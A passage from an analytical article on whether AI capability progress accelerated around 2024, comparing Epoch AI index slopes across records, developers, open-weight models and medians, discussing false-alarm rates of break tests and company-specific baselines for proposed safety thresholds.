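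The slope of 8.3 also averages a period of fast growth and a nearly flat one. The frontier rose 13.4 points a year from Google's GLaM in December 2021 to GPT-4, nearly as fast as after the break. It then rose 0.8 points in total over the 352 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. On these scores, the "doubling" could equally be a return to an earlier pace after a flat year. GLaM's 90% interval, which runs from 89 to 116, is too wide to show which explanation is right.

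### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader test on four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual problems. It prepared each measure in the four ways described earlier (records, named releases, daily maximum and daily interpolation) and fitted eight curves to each version.

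The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third included one break if that improved the BIC. The other five bent upwards by different amounts, from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

To compare them, Epoch checked how well each curve predicted models it had not yet seen:

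1. Fit the curve to the early data. For the capability index, this meant models up to June 2024.
2. Predict the later scores and record the errors.
3. Add one more observation to the early data, refit the curve and predict again.
4. Average the errors. Epoch chose predictions up to six months ahead as its main test before it began.

This is a harder test than AIC or BIC, because a curve that bends to fit noise in the early data will usually predict badly. Epoch also dropped single models, or blocks covering 10% of the days, to see whether a different curve would then fit best.

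Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. There was a jump between the lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but does not establish its shape.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and its predictions start from January 2025, after o1 was out, so the result is only slight evidence against a general speed-up from reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and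 developers can train on them directly.

Epoch's conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data, which rules out more frequent releases as the cause of the acceleration. This agreement is little evidence about AI models in general, because the records, daily values and interpolated values all come from frontier models, and the named releases come from three leading developers. None of the four datasets covered the full population of models, and none isolated open-weight models or a single developer.

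Whether progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the measure, even when the models stay the same. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on designing experiments for eight AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. One measure compares how much computing time the model and the best human expert needed to reach the same result. On that measure, the doubling time of frontier models fell from 14 months to 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) after December 2025. The other measure compares their final results and shows no acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. Halving the time a model needs to reach the expert's result doubles its score on the first measure, even if its final result is no better. The trend lines also leave out the three open-weight models that Jaffe and Sherburn judged to be behind the frontier, so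 they don't show whether progress among such models accelerated.

### Two frontiers

The September 2026 analysis compares two separate frontiers and finds a gain of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it lists by name, and every later model as reasoning. Each frontier includes only models that beat all earlier models of their own kind.

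The 6 and the 14 are therefore the rates of two overlapping series, not the frontier's pace before and after a date. The overlap lasts more than five months, during which five non-reasoning models set records in their own category while o1-mini or o1 held the overall lead. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. A single line fitted to both kinds of model would include this jump in its slope.

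The comparison shows that the best reasoning models improved faster than the best older models had. It can't show that reasoning caused the whole difference, for which there are two reasons to be cautious. Epoch notes that developers also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) at about the same time. The older kind of model had also begun to improve faster:

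| Non-reasoning records | Models | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 5 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 (June 2024 to February 2025) | 6 | 10.2 |
| All ten | 10 | 6.4 |

The figure of 6 points a year averages a slow year with a much faster eight months. If non-reasoning models had continued at 10 points a year, reasoning models would have outpaced them by closer to 4 points a year than 8. We can't check this with Epoch's data, because its rule ends the non-reasoning series at GPT-4.5. Six models over eight months are also too few to establish a rate with confidence.

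An analyst can split models by kind without predicting further acceleration. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also models base and reasoning abilities separately, but lets each level off. Its projection of METR's time horizons stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Epoch's index had not plateaued by early September, when two new records took it above its fitted line. But the index is a different measure from time horizons, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons long enough to test the forecast.

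### How often a frontier test raises a false alarm

A method for detecting acceleration should find real speed-ups without raising false alarms. Nobody knows the true trend in real data, so it can't be used to measure how often a method succeeds. Ho and colleagues therefore created artificial histories of AI progress in which they knew whether progress had accelerated.

In a typical run, Ho and colleagues simulated 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty and 600 models spread over ten years. The models' capability rose steadily until a chosen date and then rose faster by a set factor. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and estimated capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted two lines to the frontier models and flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

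With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

Ho and colleagues then ran the method on histories with no acceleration. It falsely detected acceleration in 38% of them on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They conclude that the method is useful for flagging periods to investigate but not as proof of acceleration.

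What an alarm means also depends on how common real accelerations are. If p is the share of periods with a real doubling, d the chance of detecting one and f the false-alarm rate, then

chance that an alarm is real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose one period in ten contains a real doubling and the method never misses one. If the false-alarm rate f is 38%, only 23% of alarms are correct. That share rises to 44% if f is 14% and falls to 17% if f is 54%.

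A second alarm from independent data would raise the 23% to 44%. But records, daily values and interpolation come from the same few models, so alarms from all three are little better than one. An alarm from the developer line of a company that set few records, or from a measure with different tasks, is better evidence. Even these alarms aren't fully independent if the scores come from one jointly fitted index.

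The simulated histories are also simpler than the real one. Every simulated model scatters around one shared trend, and the noise in the example is 0.05 raw units, or about 1.2 ECI points. In Epoch's real table, the 10th and 90th percentiles of models released in 2023 were 29 points apart. The simulation also omits small models disappearing from the data and developers overtaking each other, so its false-alarm rate doesn't include errors from either source.

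On the real data, the same method found a break in spring 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 raw units a year (from about 8 to 16 points). The ratio, 1.95, was just below the threshold of 2, and adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered it to about 1.7. A yes-or-no test would therefore not have flagged the acceleration that Epoch later reported, which is a good reason to publish the slopes as well as the test result.

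### A baseline for each company

The choice of models and dates will matter more if companies tie safety rules to the pace of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for AI that automates AI research, which a company crosses when, for at least three months, its frontier improves at least five times as fast as its baseline trend. The baseline comes from a fixed period. If that period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never trigger the rule.

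They applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, the line from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rose 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.7, well short of five.

For OpenAI's models, the threshold for acceleration depends heavily on the baseline period. Across the company's successive best models from GPT-4 to August 2024, the public index rose only 2.0 points a year, so a pace of 10 points a year would cross the threshold. OpenAI has averaged 14 since then and would have crossed it without any unusual burst. But its best score rose 16.5 points during 2024, because o1 arrived in December. With that year as the baseline, the threshold would be above 80 points a year. Anterola and colleagues consider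 both 2024 alone and the period from 2018 to 2024, and the longer period is less affected by the date of a single release.

### Comparing the sets

An analyst can test a claimed acceleration on several sets in six steps:

1. Choose one edition of the scores, one break date and one period on each side. Take the date from an outside event, so that each set doesn't get the date that suits it best.
2. Fit the records, the daily maximum and the named releases separately before and after the break.
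3. Do the same for each developer's successive best models and for the open-weight records.
4. Measure the yearly rise of the population median before and after. Repeat this without any class of model that disappears from the data, and within a fixed group of developers.
5. Put both slopes and their ratio in one table.
6. Remove the first and last models of each series in turn, and refit on another edition.

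The next table applies the first five steps to Epoch AI's September table. The break is 12 September 2024, the release date of o1-mini. The earlier period starts with the first suitable model in 2023, and the later one ends on 9 June 2026, the date of Claude Fable 5. The median rows compare the first halves of 2023 and 2024, and the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

| Model set | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
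|---|---|---|---|
| Records, from GPT-4 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 |
| Daily maximum, from GPT-4 | 2.6 | 14.7 | 5.6 |
| Named releases | 4.9 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI's best models | 2.0 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic's best models | 10.7 | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| Google's best models | 12.0 | 16.8 | 1.4 |
| Open-weight records | 12.1 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
| Median of all models | 22.7 | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Median without models of 20B or less | 14.9 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
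| Median of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 10.1 | 14.8 | 1.5 |

Since September 2024, every series of best models has risen by roughly 13 to 17 points a year. The series differ mainly before that date. OpenAI's best scores and the frontier barely rose for a year after GPT-4, while other developers gained 11 or 12 points a year. The ratio of 6 for the records therefore reflects a slow start at one company as well as a faster pace later.

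That ratio is also sensitive to error in the earlier slope of 2.3, which comes from five models and has a standard error of about 1.2. Moving the slope up or down by one standard error changes the ratio to about 4 or 13. When the earlier slope is near zero, the difference between the slopes is more stable than their ratio. Here the difference is about 12 points a year.

Anthropic and Google each sped up by nearly 5 points a year, so the acceleration is unlikely to have been limited to OpenAI. The evidence is thin, because Google's earlier trend line has only three models. Google's later slope also depends on the end date, since adding Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August 2026, lowers it from 16.8 to 14.1. Open-weight models sped up by only 1.4 points a year, too little to distinguish from no change.

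By contrast, the yearly rise in the median of all models fell by more than half. Part of this drop comes from composition drift, which steepened the early rise and slowed the later one. The typical release within OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did improve faster, but among all other developers the median's rise slowed from about 23 points a year to 12. The table therefore contradicts a claim that AI models in general doubled their pace in 2024, but supports a claim that the best available model improved faster from late 2024.

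Other combinations of results call for different readings:

| Pattern in the table | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Records and most developer lines speed up | Progress at the top quickened |
| Records speed up but no developer does | A faster developer overtook the leader |
| One developer speeds up and the records don't | That company is catching up, or its gains came below the frontier |
| Records speed up but the daily interpolation doesn't | A busier release schedule changed the weights in the fit |
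| The median changes but fixed groups don't | The mix of released or scored models changed |
| Only one edition or one measure shows the change | The scores or the tasks may be responsible, so more tests should come first |
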